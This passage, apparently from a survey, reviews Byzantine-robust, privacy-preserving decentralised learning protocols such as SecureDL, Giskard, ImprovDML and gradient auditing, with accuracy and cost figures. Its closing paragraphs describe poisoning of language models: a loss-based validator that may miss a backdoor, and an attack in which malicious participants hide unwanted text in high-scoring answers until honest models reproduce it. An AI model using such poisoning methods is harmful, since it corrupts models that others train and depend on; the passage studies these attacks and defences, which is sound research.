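Brave is about as accurate as one would expect from the trimmed mean. With ten terminals, two of them Byzantine, it scored 96.7% to 97.1% on MNIST under label flipping, sign flipping and random noise. Plain averaging scored 97.4% without an attack but fell to 11.4% when the attackers flipped signs. On CIFAR-10, Brave scored at least 60.9%, compared with 63.9% for plain averaging without an attack. All data came from a common source, and the tests didn't include subtler attacks such as A Little Is Enough.

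### SecureDL: checking the direction of an update

Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness*, use a secret comparison that reveals only its outcome, not the difference between the two values. Their protocol is called SecureDL. After training locally, each terminal splits its update into shares and sends one to everybody. The terminals then do the following for each terminal i:

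1. They calculate the cosine of the angle between i's update and every other update, all in shares.
2. They replace an update with zero if its cosine is below a threshold.
3. They rescale each remaining update to the length of i's own.
4. They average the results and reveal the average to i.

For example, suppose i's update is (3, 4). An honest update of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with it and passes. The reversed update (−3, −4) has a cosine of −1 and fails. The huge update (300, 400) also passes because it points in the same direction as i's, but rescaling reduces it to (3, 4), which is harmless.

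The filter doesn't need an honest majority, since each terminal compares the others' updates only with its own. But the implementation assumes that even attackers carry out the joint calculation correctly and cheat only in the updates they submit. Ghavamipour and colleagues describe authentication codes that would stop terminals from falsifying their shares. Even with these codes, a single silent terminal could block the round, because recovering a result requires all n shares.

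The privacy proof holds even if all but one of the terminals collude. In that case it guarantees very little privacy, because the colluders know every contribution to their average except one. Smaller groups could also learn something by comparing their averages if one member's filter accepted an update that another's rejected.

On CIFAR-10, the three main calculations took 0.3 seconds with three terminals, 2.2 seconds with ten and 15.9 seconds with 30. These times are for machines on a local network and exclude preparing the random numbers for multiplication. Communication grows roughly with the cube of the number of terminals, so 30 terminals send about 27 times as much data as ten.

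The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten terminals and data from a common source. Two terminals were Byzantine in the single attacks and four in the mixed attack.

| Attack | Plain average | BRIDGE | SecureDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Flipped signs | 53.8% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Enlarged updates | 13.4% | 81.6% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 16.3% | 81.3% | 81.6% |
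| Flipped labels | 60.3% | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| Mixed | 10.2% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

SecureDL scores five to six points lower than BRIDGE in two rows. The result for enlarged updates is odd because rescaling should have made that attack harmless. On MNIST, SecureDL remained accurate even with 80% Byzantine terminals.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It covers only strongly convex losses and data from a common source. Ghavamipour and colleagues take most of the proof from FLTrust, a method in which a trusted server compares updates with its own clean data. *Giskard* states that a cosine filter has no formal robustness guarantee.

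### Giskard: finding the median by asking questions

Giskard finds the median of a parameter without secret sorting. The terminals answer a series of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is your value at most p?" If more than half say yes, the median is at most p; otherwise it is higher. Each question halves the remaining range.

Suppose four honest terminals hold 1, 2, 3 and 6, a fifth is Byzantine, and all values lie between −8 and 8. The search starts with p = 0. No honest terminal says yes, so it moves up. With p = 4, three honest terminals say yes, so it moves down. With p = 2, two honest terminals say yes, so the Byzantine terminal has the deciding vote. After one more question, the result is 1.5 or 2.5, depending on that vote. The Byzantine terminal can't do more damage by claiming to hold a million, because it can only answer yes or no.

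The terminals have to count the answers without revealing them. Giskard arranges random committees in a tree, and each question goes through these steps:

1. Each terminal splits its answer, 1 or 0, into shares for a committee at the bottom of the tree.
2. The committee checks that the hidden answer b really is 1 or 0, by testing whether b(1 − b) is zero, and adds up the valid answers.
3. It passes the hidden total to the committee above it, which adds up the totals it receives.
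4. The top committee adds random noise to the final count, reveals it and announces the next question.

The protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of all terminals be Byzantine and that the attacker choose them before the committees form. Committees are large enough that the chance of one having too many Byzantine members is about one in a trillion. A committee can recover a result when some of its members send nothing or send false shares, which SecureDL can't do. Like Brave, the protocol assumes synchronous rounds, and any terminal must be able to reach any other.

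Most of the work stays within small committees, so the load on each terminal grows slowly. When 10% of terminals are Byzantine, increasing the network from a thousand to a million terminals multiplies the largest load on any one terminal by 5.1. If a single committee did all the work, the same increase would multiply its members' load by about 572.

But the load starts at 392 gigabytes and rises to 1.99 terabytes just to find the median of a single parameter with ten questions. *Giskard* calculates these figures from the count of numbers sent in each step, not from a run on a real network. Since the load grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the digit classifier with 7,840 weights would need about 3.1 petabytes per round at the busiest of a thousand terminals. One training round would take months on a 1-gigabit connection. The committees must also grow as the Byzantine share approaches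 a quarter. With a million terminals, the load for one parameter is 146 gigabytes when 5% are Byzantine and 3.09 petabytes when 20% are.

The accuracy tests simulated the median without encryption, on 100 terminals of which 25 were Byzantine. The attackers knew every honest update, although encryption would hide these in practice. With moderately different data on MNIST, accuracy was 96% when attackers sent the reversed average of the honest updates and 98% under the A Little Is Enough attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 21% and 31%, respectively. A more elaborate rule called CAF reached 59% and 67% on CIFAR-10, but its calculations are too demanding to perform while keeping the updates hidden.

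### Adding noise instead

A terminal can also add random noise to its gradient before sending it. This needs no extra messages, works on sparse networks, and protects against eavesdroppers as well as neighbours. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's or one terminal's data can change the likelihood of any outcome. The limit is a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

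But noise also hides attackers. Suppose 100 terminals each add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a parameter. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, which may be tolerable. But the individual reports are so spread out that a false report shifted by 1 looks ordinary, and 24 such reports move the average by 0.24. If the terminals instead computed the average in secret and then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the result would be just as noisy, but the honest reports would stay close together and the false ones would stand out.

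*Giskard* compared adding noise after aggregation with having each terminal add its own noise first. The test used EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, and 11,850 terminals, 24% of them Byzantine. When the attackers sent a reversed honest average and ε was 100, noise after aggregation gave 63.1% accuracy. With noise added by each terminal, CAF reached 16.0% and the median 10%. When the attackers flipped signs instead and ε was 10, noise after aggregation gave about 91%, some 56 percentage points more than the alternatives.

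But these privacy guarantees are weak. With ε = 10, one terminal's data could make an outcome 22,000 times as likely, and with ε = 100, that factor could have 44 digits. Stricter privacy would require more noise, which would reduce accuracy further.

*ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce this drawback while still adding noise at each terminal. This Liu is not the survey's first author. Each terminal adds Gaussian noise to its gradient, takes a step and sends the result. It then moves towards a point inside the convex hull of its honest neighbours' models, so that aggregation adds no error from outside the hull.

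Relying on the convex hull again makes this approach impractical for large models. A terminal would need more than 7,841 neighbours to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour while training the digit classifier.

ImprovDML also replaces differential privacy with concentrated geo-privacy, whose protection weakens as two inputs get farther apart. This requires less noise because very different inputs don't have to look alike. But a hospital whose gradients differ greatly from everyone else's may be the one that most needs protection.

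Liu and colleagues reject SecureDL's approach partly because of how much computation and communication it requires, which is a fair objection. They also object that secure computation has to approximate some of the functions inside a neural network. That doesn't apply to SecureDL, because each terminal trains its network unencrypted on its own machine and hides only the resulting update.

### Auditing gradients on public data

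When the training data aren't secret, participants can check each other's work by repeating it. For example, volunteers who train a language model on public text can do this.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol for this case. A shared random number determines which examples each terminal must use, so any terminal can recompute any other's gradient. Each round works like this:

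1. Every terminal computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that commits it to that gradient.
2. It cuts the gradient into n pieces and sends one to each terminal. Each terminal combines the pieces it receives with a clipping rule and returns the result, so nobody has to download n whole gradients.
3. The terminals jointly draw a new random number, which selects validators and the terminals they must check.
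4. A validator recomputes its target's gradient and compares the hashes. If they differ, it makes an accusation, and the others repeat the calculation and expel whichever of the two was wrong.

A terminal must commit to its gradient before it learns whether anyone will check it, so it can't wait to see whether it is safe to cheat. Another test, which uses random numbers, catches terminals that combine the pieces incorrectly. Expelling terminals that make false accusations discourages such accusations.

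Suppose seven of 16 terminals are Byzantine and one validator checks one other terminal per round. A given Byzantine terminal is checked with probability 1/16, and the validator is then honest with probability 9/15, so the chance of catching a terminal that cheats is 3.75% per round. The terminal has a 15% chance of going uncaught through 50 rounds of cheating and a 2% chance through 100. If the validator skips its own training in the round when it does the check, the audit uses about 6% of the network's computing power.

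An attacker that cheats only once escapes detection 96% of the time, so the protocol still needs the clipping rule to limit the damage in each round. It also needs a way to stop an expelled attacker from returning under a false identity. Honest terminals must reproduce each other's gradients exactly, because changing a single bit changes the hash, and this is difficult when their hardware differs.

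Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on ALBERT-large, a language model, with 16 terminals, seven of them Byzantine. The attacks disrupted training at first, but it recovered after the audits removed the attackers. The same protocol would not suit hospitals that must keep patient data private, because a validator needs the data it is checking.

### Open training runs on the internet

Recent projects that accept volunteers' computers also check their work, but use special machines to do so. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), by the company Prime Intellect, describes the training of a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The volunteers' machines generated answers to problems, and a separate group of training nodes used those answers to update the model, then sent out the new version. Each volunteer also sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A validator can check whether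 the volunteer ran the right model by recomputing those calculations, which is much faster than generating the answer, and comparing them with the fingerprint.

In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) let anyone contribute updates to a 1.2-billion-parameter model and paid contributors in digital tokens. Validators measured the model's loss before and after applying a contribution and ranked contributors by their scores over time. This check resembles the loss test in UBAR and Basil and may likewise miss a backdoor that doesn't affect the loss on ordinary text.

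Neither project is fully decentralised in the sense used here. In the first, volunteers never exchange models with each other, and everyone depends on the training nodes. In the second, the validators' scores decide whose work counts, so an attacker who controlled enough validators could influence the model without having to get bad work past any test.

Checks are necessary even when participants exchange only text. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked a decentralised form of reinforcement learning in which terminals share their answers to problems and learn from the best ones. Malicious terminals hid unwanted text in answers that still scored well, and within 50 rounds the honest models in some tests were reproducing it every time. The paper's proposed defences stopped up to 100% of the attacks. They use different checks depending on whether all terminals train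 the same model.
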